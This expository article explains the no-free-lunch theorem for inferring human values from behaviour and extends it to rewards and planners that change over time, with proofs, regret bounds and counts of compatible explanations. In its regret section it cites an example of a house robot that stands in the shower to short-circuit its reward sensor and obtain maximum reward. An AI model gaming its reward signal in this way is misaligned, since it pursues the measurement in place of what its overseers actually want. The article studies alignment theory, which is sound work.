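# The no-free-lunch theorem for value learning when rewards change over time

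## What does the original no-free-lunch theorem for value learning say?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to build machines that work out what a person wants from evidence, usually the person's behaviour, so that nobody has to write those wants down by hand. The no-free-lunch theorem for value learning states that behaviour alone, however much of it an observer collects, fits every possible set of wants, because the observer does not know how well the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and argued that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. The name recalls older theorems about optimisation, which show that no search method beats any other across all possible problems. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that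 the person's wants and way of acting on them stay fixed, and any analysis of what happens when both may change has to start from this case.

### A person as a planner and a reward

Suppose Anna wakes each morning in one of two states, a workday or a day off. In either state she has two actions, getting up and pressing snooze. She presses snooze on workdays and gets up on days off.

That rule is her *policy*, which assigns an action to each state. The world consists of the states, the actions, a starting state and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. In Anna's case, the calendar determines the next state regardless of her action. A *reward function* represents what she wants by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, which makes four numbers for Anna.

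A *planner* is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how a person gets from what they want to what they do, including all their rationality, biases and errors. If a planner p and a reward function R satisfy p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows, then p and R form a *compatible pair*, or a decomposition of the policy.

Anna's morning policy has at least two natural decompositions, each with a different planner and reward function. She may dislike her job, prefer being late to being early, and do exactly what serves that preference. Or she may want very much to be on time but lack the willpower whenever the day ahead looks unpleasant.

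Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in states that have never come up. Further observation would therefore teach the observer nothing. They also restrict policies to fixed rules that depend only on the current state. This loses little generality, since the description of the state can include the person's whole history.

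### Inverse reinforcement learning and its milder ambiguities

Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training machines by trial and error, starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function from which an artificial agent could learn to act well in some domain (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Economists had long worked on much the same problem under another name. The examples in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) include a labour economist who infers what workers value from their choices between job offers, and an engineer who watches expert drivers to extract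 a reward function that reproduces their driving.

Inferring rewards from actions requires a planner, and researchers have mostly assumed one. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent was optimal and looked for the reward function under which its policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later work has largely replaced this assumption with noisy rationality, under which a person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value and so rarely makes serious mistakes.

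Some ambiguity remains even then. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) classified this ambiguity for the case of an optimal agent. They call part of it *representational*. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes which policy is best, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Such rescaling is harmless because it only changes the units. Amin and Singh also classify the constant reward function as representational ambiguity, although it makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour.

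The other part, *experimental* ambiguity, arises when the environment never forces the choice that would distinguish two reward functions. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y and pass through y whenever a shortest route leads there. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one such maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

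Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set the transitions freely can remove this second ambiguity. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble over the best and worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the choice flips. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed.

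*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a comparable result for noisily rational agents in one fixed environment. An observer cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward from such an agent's behaviour. One is any change to the reward for actions that never occur. The other is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for the current state and subtracts the expected bonus for the next state. Along any course of action, the bonuses cancel except for the one at the start, so the agent has no reason to choose differently.

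All these results depend on a known planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object to the usual choices of planner because people err systematically: they forget, plan only a few steps ahead, hold false beliefs and give too much weight to the near future. Unlike random noise, these repeated mistakes don't average out over many observations. An observer who assumes Anna is noisily rational will count each workday snooze as further evidence that she wants to be late.

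### The theorem and its proof

Once the planner is unknown, nothing holds the reward function in place. Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

The proof is two lines long. For the first part, let p be the *indifferent planner* for π, which outputs π for every reward function, so p(R) = π. The second part follows from the definition of p being able to produce π.

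So every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. Anna may want to be on time, want to be late, or care only about the colour of her curtains. For each of these reward functions, there is a planner under which she snoozes on workdays and gets up on days off.

Banning the indifferent planner because it ignores the reward, and so hardly counts as planning, does not help. For any reward function R, we can define a planner that returns π when given R, and when given any other reward function returns the best policy for it. This planner responds to the reward function in every case but one, and pairing it with R still produces the observed behaviour. Excluding it would require saying which errors a person can plausibly make, which is already an assumption about the planner.

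The same gap appears in probabilistic terms. The chance of seeing policy π, given the reward function R, is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

It cannot be calculated without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Suppose an observer tries to stay neutral by treating each of the four policies open to Anna as an equally likely output of her planner, whatever the reward. Her actual policy then has a probability of one quarter under every reward function, so even years of watching her do not change the observer's beliefs about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be does not follow from what is without a further premise.

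More detailed evidence about how an agent works internally does not obviously supply that premise. In an informal post on the result, Armstrong describes an agent that presses button 0 until an outsider presses a separate button, X. The agent then presses button 1 instead, and each further press of X makes it switch again. The agent may want button 0 pressed, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want button 1 pressed, in which case X frees it from some constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing, in which case the agent is fully rational throughout and its preferences change. Someone who has read the agent's complete program can still hold any of these three views.

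### What a wrong guess can cost

An ambiguity matters little if every candidate recommends roughly the same course of action. To measure the stakes, Armstrong and Mindermann turn to *regret*. Let a machine act on the person's behalf by following some policy π. Its regret under a reward function R is the expected total reward of the best policy for R minus the expected total reward of π. They then take over a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*:

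max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function. By Theorem 1, every reward function is compatible with what the person did, so the observer cannot rule that one out.

Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a machine's reward signal may be corrupt. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If the signal could be corrupted in any way, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to their own problem because, they argue, not knowing which reward function to maximise amounts to having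 a reward channel with arbitrary corruption.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, which is −R when rewards lie between −1 and 1. It uses the R with the widest gap between the best policy's total reward, M, and the worst policy's, m. A policy that earns v under R has regret M − v. Under −R, it earns −v and the best policy earns −m, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half that maximum.

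Anna has a bedside assistant that can either wake her on a workday or let her sleep. If being up on time is worth 1 to her and oversleeping is worth −1, an assistant that always lets her sleep loses 2 each workday compared with waking her. If the values are reversed, it loses nothing. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in both cases, and by the theorem no assistant can guarantee a smaller loss, even if it knows Anna's policy completely.

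This bound applies to the worst case. An assistant with sensible prior beliefs about people might do very well on average, but only because of those beliefs, which Theorem 1 shows it can't get from Anna's behaviour alone.

### Simplicity and the degenerate explanations

Preferring simpler explanations usually resolves the problem that no-free-lunch results raise. For example, infinitely many rules continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but one of them is much simpler than most, so we can choose that one. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that preferring simplicity does not solve the problem of inferring what an agent wants.

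Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A string of a million nines has a much shorter description than a string of a million random digits. Description length does not include the program's running time, though other measures of simplicity do. It also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length needed to describe one language in the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true account of Anna and every other account takes a million symbols. The results therefore hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a technical sense that Armstrong and Mindermann define.

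Three compatible pairs can be built mechanically from the policy. Such pairs are *degenerate explanations* because they restate the behaviour without adding insight.

- The indifferent planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do precisely what she does.
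- The second pair with both signs reversed. The planner now picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does. She hates everything she does and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.

In the second pair, Anna earns 1 for snoozing and 0 for getting up on a workday, so the greedy planner snoozes. On a day off, she earns 1 for getting up and 0 for snoozing, so the greedy planner gets up. This matches her policy, and reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives the same policy. On a workday, for example, snoozing then earns −1 and getting up earns 0, so a planner that picks the lowest reward snoozes.

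An assistant that acted on the first explanation would have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. If it acted on the second, it would try to keep Anna's habits exactly as they are, including the snoozing. If it acted on the third, it would try to make her do anything except what she does now.

Armstrong and Mindermann show in Proposition 7 that all three degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. The proof starts with the shortest program that outputs the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. An added instruction applies that pair's planner to its reward function, which yields the policy π. A few more instructions build a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and combine it with the zero reward. The resulting program outputs the first degenerate pair and is longer than the original only by the added instructions. For the second pair, the extra instructions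 define a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise, along with a search for the highest value, which is a short loop in most languages. The third pair needs two more minus signs.

These additions don't get longer when the person is more complicated. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 200. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* when operations of this kind add at most c bits, and they count two pairs as comparably simple when their lengths differ by at most c. The proposition follows directly from these definitions.

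Much therefore depends on the size of c, but the paper gives no figure for it, only a value that "we feel is intuitively low enough". A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a difference of 200 bits, though small compared with a million, changes the weight by a factor of 2^200. Proposition 7 alone does not rule out that, if the true explanation happened to be the shortest, such a prior could still strongly favour it over the degenerate ones.

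Proposition 8 shows that any compatible pair (p, R), including the sensible explanation, has a reversed counterpart that is about equally simple. Define the negative planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so that it responds to each reward function as p would respond to the opposite one. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π, so the reversed pair fits the behaviour exactly as well. A program for it needs only two extra minus signs. Reversing the signs again restores the original pair, so neither can be more than c bits longer than the other. For example, suppose one explanation of Anna's behaviour is that she wants to be on time but has a weak will. Another, equally simple to within c bits, is that she wants to be late but acts, with the same weak will, as though she wanted to be on time.

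### The part that is argued and not proved

Favouring simplicity would mislead an observer outright only if the sensible explanation were clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it is. They include this claim in their opening "informal simplicity theorem", but call it Conjecture 9 when they defend it. By "sensible" they mean in line with human judgements about rationality. Nobody has formalised these judgements, and they remark that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. They give three reasons for believing the conjecture.

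The first ground is the amount of detail in human error. In experiments on anchoring bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that captures Anna's wants and her failings would have to contain the size of every such bias in every situation. The second ground is that people judge rationality differently even when they agree on what the behaviour was. Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways, and participants shown arguments about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choice under risk, sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational. Choosing one decomposition therefore adds information about who is judging, which the policy does not contain. The third ground is that philosophers and economists have long looked for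 a simple way to infer wants from behaviour and have not found one.

These grounds are not equally strong. The complexity of a sensible pair does not make it more complex than its rivals, because the degenerate pairs contain the whole policy, and a human policy is complex too. If Anna's brain really did work by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for her policy might use that very pair, so specifying the pair would add almost nothing to its length. The second ground is more relevant to the comparison because it concerns information beyond the policy, but it does not show that the shortest description of the policy leaves that information out. The third is a track record, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not proof.

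If the conjecture is false, the degenerate pairs and the mirror image are still within c bits of the sensible pair, so a preference for short descriptions is at best an unreliable guide. If it is true, that preference leads away from the sensible explanation.

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people infer one another's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people cannot have learned these assumptions from observation. They call them *normative assumptions*.

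## What becomes of the theorem when rewards and planners can change at every step?

In Armstrong's informal post, an agent switches from button B(0) to button B(1) when an outsider presses X. This is the smallest case of an agent whose behaviour changes. Each of the three readings of the switch describes what the agent wants, and its ability to act on those wants, before and after X is pressed.

| Reading | Before X | After X |
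|---|---|---|
| Overridden | wants B(0) and acts on it | still wants B(0) but cannot act on it |
| Released | wants B(1) but cannot act on it | still wants B(1) and acts on it |
| Switched | wants B(0) and acts on it | wants B(1) and acts on it |

If X overrides or releases the agent, the reward function stays the same and the planner changes. If X switches what the agent enjoys, the planner stays the same and the reward function changes. A reader of the post asked why these interpretations are more natural than others, such as one that rewards the agent for the total number of presses on either button. Under that reward, the agent does equally well before and after X.

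Armstrong argues that every human has some equivalent of X, because surgery, drugs or manipulation could change how anyone behaves. Less dramatic changes raise the same question. Suppose Anna, who snoozed on workdays in March, gets up on workdays in October. She may have always wanted to be on time and finally found the willpower. She may still want to be late but fear her new manager. Or she may have come to like her job.

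Anna's new habit is a *visible change*, a change of reward or planner that alters the policy. A *hidden change* alters the reward or planner but not the policy. No published paper appears to state the no-free-lunch theorem for either kind of change. The results below follow from the static theorem, and most of the proofs take a line or two.

### Three ways to write down a change

The quickest way is to put time into the state. Replace each state s by the pairs (s, t), one for each time step t from 1 to T. If R_t is the reward function at step t and π_t is the policy, define

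R⁺((s, t), a) = R_t(s, a) and π⁺(s, t) = π_t(s)

Once the state includes the time, a reward that changes every day becomes a single fixed reward function R⁺ over a larger set of states. If Anna liked being late in March and dislikes it in October, she has one fixed preference about lateness-in-March and another about lateness-in-October. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe an environment with changing rewards and transitions as a fixed environment whose states include the time.

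A changing reward can also be written as a fixed one that depends on the history of events instead of the date. Armstrong writes the "switched" reading of his agent as one fixed reward, which counts presses of B(0) while the number of X presses is even and presses of B(1) while it is odd. If nobody can observe what drives the change, a modeller can add an unobserved component to the state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023), a paper on estimating how well a policy would perform in a changing environment, notes that this component can include any source of change.

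Theorem 1 holds for any set of states, so every reward function over the enlarged states has a planner that turns it into π⁺. In that sense the theorem already covered people who change, because Armstrong and Mindermann let the state include a person's history. But once the states are enlarged, the reward and the planner are both fixed, so we can no longer distinguish a change in the reward from a change in the planner, as we wanted to.

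To keep that question, give each step its own pair. A *compatible sequence* is a planner p_t and a reward function R_t for each step, with

p_t(R_t) = π_t for t = 1, …, T

Here each day's planner takes only that day's reward function as input. Anna may plan ahead for next week, but only as if she will still want what she wants today. Expecting to care about money at fifty therefore cannot be her reason for saving it now.

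People do sometimes act on wants they expect to have. To allow for that, let a single planner P take the whole sequence of reward functions and return the whole sequence of policies:

P(R_1, …, R_T) = (π_1, …, π_T)

Mathematically, this is a planner over the enlarged states, because a reward function on state-time pairs is a list of reward functions, one per step. The step-by-step version is the special case where π_t depends only on R_t.

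### Four results for step-by-step planners

Take any sequence of policies π_1, …, π_T and let the observer know all of it.

1. If planners may change, every sequence of reward functions fits the behaviour.
2. A single unchanging planner also fits the behaviour, with any sequence of reward functions in which no function recurs with a different policy.
3. If planners may change, every single unchanging reward function fits the behaviour.
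4. If the planner and the reward function both stay the same, the policy must stay the same too.

The proof of the first result repeats the static proof at each of the T steps, taking p_t to be the indifferent planner for π_t, so that p_t(R_t) = π_t.

For the second, we can define one planner p by setting p(R_t) = π_t for each reward function in the sequence and letting p return anything for the others. The proviso rules out the only possible conflict, where the same reward function would need two different outputs, for example if R_3 and R_8 were the same but π_3 and π_8 differed.

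This condition excludes very little. If a reward function does recur with a different policy, changing one of its numbers by one part in a billion makes the two occurrences distinct, and the construction works. Even a sensible planner can change its policy in response to so small a difference. The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, does so whenever two rewards are nearly equal. If snoozing is worth 0.500001 to Anna and getting up is worth 0.5, she snoozes. If the value of snoozing drops by 0.000002, she gets up.

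The greedy planner can fit any behaviour by itself. If Anna's reward each day is 1 for whatever her policy prescribes that day and 0 for anything else, then she is always perfectly rational about immediate rewards, and only her tastes change.

Economists have found this result for a fixed rational planner. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) study a consumer who always buys the best bundle she can afford but whose tastes may shift between periods. If her taste for every good may shift in every period, the model has as many free parameters as observations and can fit any record of prices and purchases. They then allow her taste to shift for only one good, in their case tobacco. The model can still fit any finite record, provided she buys a different amount of tobacco in every period.

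A change of taste acts like a tax or subsidy that only the consumer can see. If she comes to like cigarettes less, she behaves as someone with her old tastes would at a higher price. An analyst who can set this invisible price freely for each period can make it high enough to explain any apparent inconsistency. But in periods when she buys the same amount of tobacco, the taste term drops out of the comparison, and her other purchases must pass the ordinary test for stable tastes. The proviso about recurring reward functions has a similar role in the second result.

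The third result is a special case of the first, in which the reward sequence is constant. For any reward R, the indifferent planners give p_t(R) = π_t at every step. Anna may have wanted to be late every day of her life, while only her ability to act on that wish changed. Together with the second result, this means that any record of changing behaviour can be explained by changes in wants alone, and also by changes in the way of acting on them alone.

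The fourth result follows from the definition of a function. If p(R) = π_1 and p(R) = π_2, then π_1 = π_2. This is the only one of the four cases that behaviour can rule out. Anna's new habit in October refutes every account in which she has a single planner and a single reward function over the two states "workday" and "day off".

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann give a small version of this test by adding a switch to every state. The person follows her ordinary policy when the switch is at 0 and a different one when it is at 1. They consider two planners, one always rational and the other rational only when the switch is at 0, and two reward functions, one that ignores the switch and one that changes with it. Three of the four combinations fit her behavior. The always-rational planner with the reward function that ignores the switch does not, because it predicts the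 same behavior at both settings.

Passing the test reveals little, because even if Anna never changes her habits, the static theorem still pairs every reward function with some planner that fits. Failing it refutes an account only under a particular description of the state. If the state includes the month, one planner and one reward function cover both March and October, and Anna's switch in October no longer counts as a change. We can't tell from her conduct whether "October" belongs in the description of her situation or marks a change in Anna herself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that when people's evaluations depend on their cognitive state, adding that state to the description does not settle which evaluation should count.

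### When the planner looks ahead

A person who plans ahead can change her behaviour without changing her wants or her way of acting on them. Suppose Anna takes a job that lasts ten days. Each time she gets up on time, her reward on every later day rises by 0.05, while snoozing gives her 0.18 at once. With four or more days still to come, getting up gains her at least 0.20, so she gets up. With three days to come, it gains her only 0.15, so she snoozes. A fully rational Anna with one fixed reward function therefore gets up for six days and snoozes for four. Applying the test in the fourth result would lead us to conclude wrongly that her reward function or planner had changed.

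The test still fails if we require the same planning rule at every step. The rule could take as its input the list of reward functions for today and all remaining days. That list has ten entries on the first day, nine on the second, and so on, so the input never repeats, even if Anna's reward function never changes. Because the length of the list identifies the day, we can define the rule to return π_1 for lists of ten, π_2 for lists of nine, and whatever else is needed to match the record. A test is possible only if the observer excludes time from both the planner's input and the state, or specifies which planner the person uses.

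Most of the published work takes the second option and fixes a noisily rational planner that looks ahead. In the version that Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use, the person at step t gives each action the value

Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

where r_t is the reward function at that step, with no bound on its values, γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of the future, and V_{t+1}(s′) is the value of being in the next state s′. She then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q_t(s, a)). The value V_t(s) of a state is the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials, and after the last step it is zero.

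Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had shown that this planner can produce any sequence of policies in which every action has some chance of occurring. Choose any number ν_t(s) for each state and step, with ν equal to zero after the last step, and set

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

We can check this by working backwards from the end. If the value of each state at step t + 1 is ν_{t+1}, then the middle term cancels the expected future value, which leaves Q_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s). The sum of exp(Q_t(s, a)) over all actions is exp(ν_t(s)), because the probabilities add up to 1. So the value of the state is ν_t(s), and the probability of each action is π_t(a | s).

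The numbers ν_t(s) can be chosen freely, and the choice can reverse which action has the higher immediate reward. Suppose Anna snoozes with probability 0.8 and γ is 1. The total value of snoozing must then exceed that of getting up by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. If snoozing leaves her rested tomorrow and getting up leaves her tired, an analyst can attribute this difference to today's reward and treat tomorrow's two states as equally good. The analyst can also assume that being rested tomorrow is worth 2.77 more than being tired. Today's reward for snoozing is then 1.39 lower than today's reward for getting up, and Anna snoozes for the sake of tomorrow, against her immediate preference.

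Shehab and colleagues write that when rewards may vary, this ambiguity can arise at every time step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and there too the bonus that leaves behaviour unchanged can differ from step to step. All of this ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly how Anna plans.

Requiring the reward to stay constant restores a test for this planner because, as Cao and colleagues point out, an arbitrary sequence of policies need not come from any constant reward function. On Anna's original mornings, the calendar determines her next state whatever she does, so the expected future value is the same for both actions and doesn't affect her choice. A constant reward function then gives constant action probabilities, and a single change of habit rules out a constant reward. In the ten-day job, her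 actions do affect later states, and a constant reward function allows some changes of habit but not all.

### Reversing the signs one step at a time

The static theorem's trick of negating both planner and reward works at each step separately. The negative planner −p responds to each reward function as p would respond to its opposite. Replacing (p_t, R_t) by (−p_t, −R_t) at any set of steps in a compatible sequence leaves the behaviour unchanged, since (−p_t)(−R_t) = p_t(R_t) = π_t.

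There are 2^T ways to pick the steps, including none and all of them. The resulting sequences all differ as long as no R_t is zero everywhere, because a non-zero reward function differs from its negative. Ten mornings give 1,024 sequences. In the static case, given the sizes of Anna's rewards, the observer could at least say that she wanted either to be on time every morning or to be late every morning. Now she may want to be on time on Mondays and late on Tuesdays, with a planner that reverses overnight to match.

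These reversals are not visible in behavior. Suppose Anna has one planner, one non-zero reward function and one fixed habit. If the signs of both her planner and her reward function are reversed on every second day, what she wants and how she acts on it change each night, but her behavior stays the same. So a constant policy does not show that a person's planner and rewards are constant.

The argument needs slightly more care when the planner takes the whole sequence of rewards, since changing Tuesday's reward might affect what Anna does on Monday. Let σ be the operation that reverses the signs of the reward functions at the chosen steps, and let P′ be the planner that applies σ to its input and passes the result to P. Applying σ twice restores the original rewards, so P′ returns for the reversed rewards what P returns for the original ones. The count of 2^T holds here too.

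### The regret bound with time in the state

Everitt and colleagues' bound on regret requires a finite set of states and an observer who cannot rule out any reward function on those states. The set stays finite when each state is paired with each of T time steps, and by the first result the behaviour is compatible with every sequence of rewards. So whatever policy a machine follows on Anna's behalf, its regret under some compatible sequence of rewards is at least half of the largest possible regret.

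Over 250 workdays with the earlier rewards of 1 and −1, Anna's bedside assistant can lose at most 500, and no assistant can guarantee an expected loss below half of that, 250. This is true whether her wants are fixed or change daily.

A reliable answer is worth less when rewards can change without restriction, because an observer who has overcome the static theorem at one step, by whatever means, has to overcome it again at the next. Suppose that on the first morning the assistant learns for certain what Anna wants that day. If her wants are fixed, it knows what to do on all 250 days, and its worst-case loss falls to zero. If they can change every day without restriction, it has learned about only one day, and its worst-case loss falls only from 250 to 249.

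### One observation per step

So far the observer has known the person's whole policy at every step, as in the static theorem. An observer could approach this ideal by watching a person who does not change. Cao and colleagues estimate a fixed policy by the share of visits to each state on which the person takes each action. These shares converge to the true probabilities if every state keeps recurring.

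If a person's policy may change at every step, an observer's estimate of it doesn't converge. Each step occurs only once, so the observer sees one action in one state. On a workday in October, nobody sees what Anna would have done had it been a day off. If she acts with some randomness, even her policy for workdays remains unclear that day, since a single snooze is consistent with any nonzero probability of snoozing.

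Lecarpentier and Rachelson identify the difficulty in their own setting, where a machine acts in a changing environment. Adding time to the state is trivial when the machine can repeat the task, because it can then visit each moment many times. If it goes through the task only once, it can't explore along the time axis. Cao and colleagues likewise remark that over a finite horizon an observer needs many runs from start to finish, whereas one long run is enough for a policy that stays fixed. A robot in a simulator can supply those runs, but Anna can't, because she lives only once.

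Every sequence that fits Anna's full policy also fits a partial record of what she did, and further sequences fit only the record. The first three results therefore still hold, but the test in the fourth becomes weaker. One snooze and one prompt rising, both on workdays, still rule out a fixed planner with a fixed reward function if Anna's policy is deterministic, but they rule out nothing if it may be random. If the state contains her whole history, no state recurs, so the test has no two occasions to compare.

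Choosing the policy that best fits the behavior makes the problem worse. Suppose Anna snoozes on five of ten workdays. A fixed policy of snoozing with probability one half gives that exact record a probability of 1 in 1,024, while a policy that changes each day to prescribe whatever she did gives it a probability of 1. An observer who judges policies only by how probable they make the record will conclude that Anna never acted randomly and that her policy changed repeatedly.

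Researchers who work with real data get round this by pooling observations, which requires an assumption about what they have in common. Adams and colleagues follow British birth cohorts through repeated household surveys, which need not include the same people each time. They treat a place in the cohort's distribution as if it were one person over time. To do this, they assume that changes in taste never alter how people rank by the amount of tobacco they would buy at given prices and budgets. That assumption would fail if a heavy smoker quit while a light smoker carried on.

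## How fast does the number of possible explanations grow with time?

Armstrong and Mindermann let a reward be any number between −1 and 1, so even a single policy has infinitely many compatible pairs. The pairs can be counted if the observer considers only a finite list of reward functions. No published paper appears to contain the counts below, but they require only the definitions of a planner and a compatible pair, and basic combinatorics.

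### One morning

Suppose every morning is a workday, so there is only one state, and Anna can either snooze or get up. She has two possible policies. The observer considers three reward functions. *Late* gives 1 for snoozing and −1 for getting up, *on time* gives the opposite, and *no preference* gives 0 for both.

A planner assigns one of the two policies to each of the three reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 8 × 3 = 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Anna snoozes, so if her reward function is *late*, her planner must assign snoozing to *late*. It can assign either policy to the other two reward functions, which leaves four planners. The same reasoning gives four planners for *on time* and four for *no preference*, so 12 of the 24 pairs are compatible with what she did.

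With r reward functions and N policies, there are N^r planners and r·N^r pairs. Fixing the planner's output for the reward function Anna actually has leaves N^(r−1) planners, so the number of compatible pairs is

r·N^(r−1)

This is always 1/N of all pairs. For n states and m actions, N is m^n, so N is 4 for Anna once the example includes days off again.

### Ten mornings

Anna now snoozes ten mornings in a row. If her reward function and planner can both change every night, any of the 12 compatible pairs could explain each morning. That leaves 12^10 = 61,917,364,224 compatible sequences out of 24^10 (about 63 trillion) possible sequences, or one in 1,024. In general, (r·N^(r−1))^T sequences remain after T steps, which is a fraction N^(−T) of the total.

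The observer has ruled out 99.9% of the explanations but none of the 3^10 = 59,049 reward sequences. For each reward sequence, 4^10 = 1,048,576 planner sequences still produce ten mornings of snoozing. The observer has only learned which planners go with which rewards.

Restricting what can change lowers the count, though by very different amounts.

| What may change | Compatible sequences over T mornings | When T = 10 | Different reward sequences among them |
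|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| The pair, at most once | 12 + 132(T − 1) | 1,200 | 57 |
| The reward function only | 3^T + 3·2^T + 3 | 62,124 | 59,049 |
| The planner only | 3·4^T | 3,145,728 | 3 |
| Both | 12^T | 61,917,364,224 | 59,049 |

If nothing changes, the observer picks one of the 12 pairs and keeps it. If the pair may change once, the change can happen on any of nine nights, with 12 possible pairs before it and 11 other pairs after it. That adds 9 × 12 × 11 = 1,188 sequences to the 12 without a change.

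When only the reward function changes, the number of reward sequences a planner fits depends on how many of the three reward functions it maps to snoozing. The indifferent planner for snoozing maps all three to snoozing, so it fits all 3^10 = 59,049 reward sequences. Three planners map exactly two to snoozing, and each fits 2^10 = 1,024 sequences. Three more map exactly one to snoozing, and each fits one sequence. The last planner always outputs getting up and fits none. The total is 59,049 + 3,072 + 3 = 62,124 possible explanations.

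The indifferent planner accounts for 95% of that sum. Without it, 3,075 explanations remain, and the count grows roughly as 2^T instead of 3^T. The number of explanations can still grow exponentially when the observer knows the planner exactly. Suppose Anna always takes the action she prefers and snoozes when she has no preference. Each morning, she may have wanted to be late or had no preference, which leaves 1,024 possible reward sequences.

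When only the planner changes, there are three choices for the fixed reward function and four compatible planners for each of the ten mornings, so there are 3 × 4^10 possible explanations.

### Constant, polynomial and exponential growth

Write M for the number of compatible pairs at each step, which is 12 here. If the pair may change at most K times, the number of compatible sequences is

Σ C(T − 1, k) · M · (M − 1)^k, summed over k from 0 to K

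where C(T − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose the k nights on which the changes happen. For a fixed K this is a polynomial in T of degree K. With one change allowed, the count rises from 1,200 after ten mornings to 13,080 after a hundred. Allowing a second change gives 53,472 after ten mornings. If K is as large as T − 1, there is no restriction left, and by the binomial theorem the sum is M^T.

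A limit on how often the pair changes on average is much weaker than a limit on the total number of changes. If Anna may change at most once every ten mornings on average, the number of nights to choose from and the number of changes both grow with T, so the count is exponential again, at roughly 1.76^T. This is far below 12^T but eventually exceeds every polynomial.

These formulas assume that Anna always does the same thing. Suppose instead that she snoozes for five mornings and gets up for the next five. If both the planner and the reward function can change every morning, there are still 12^10 compatible sequences, because each morning has 12 compatible pairs whatever she does. If only the planner can change, there are still 3,145,728. But no single pair fits all ten mornings. If the pair can change once, it must change between the fifth and sixth mornings, which leaves 12 × 12 = 144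 sequences. If the planner is fixed and the reward function can change every morning, the number falls from 62,124 to 192.

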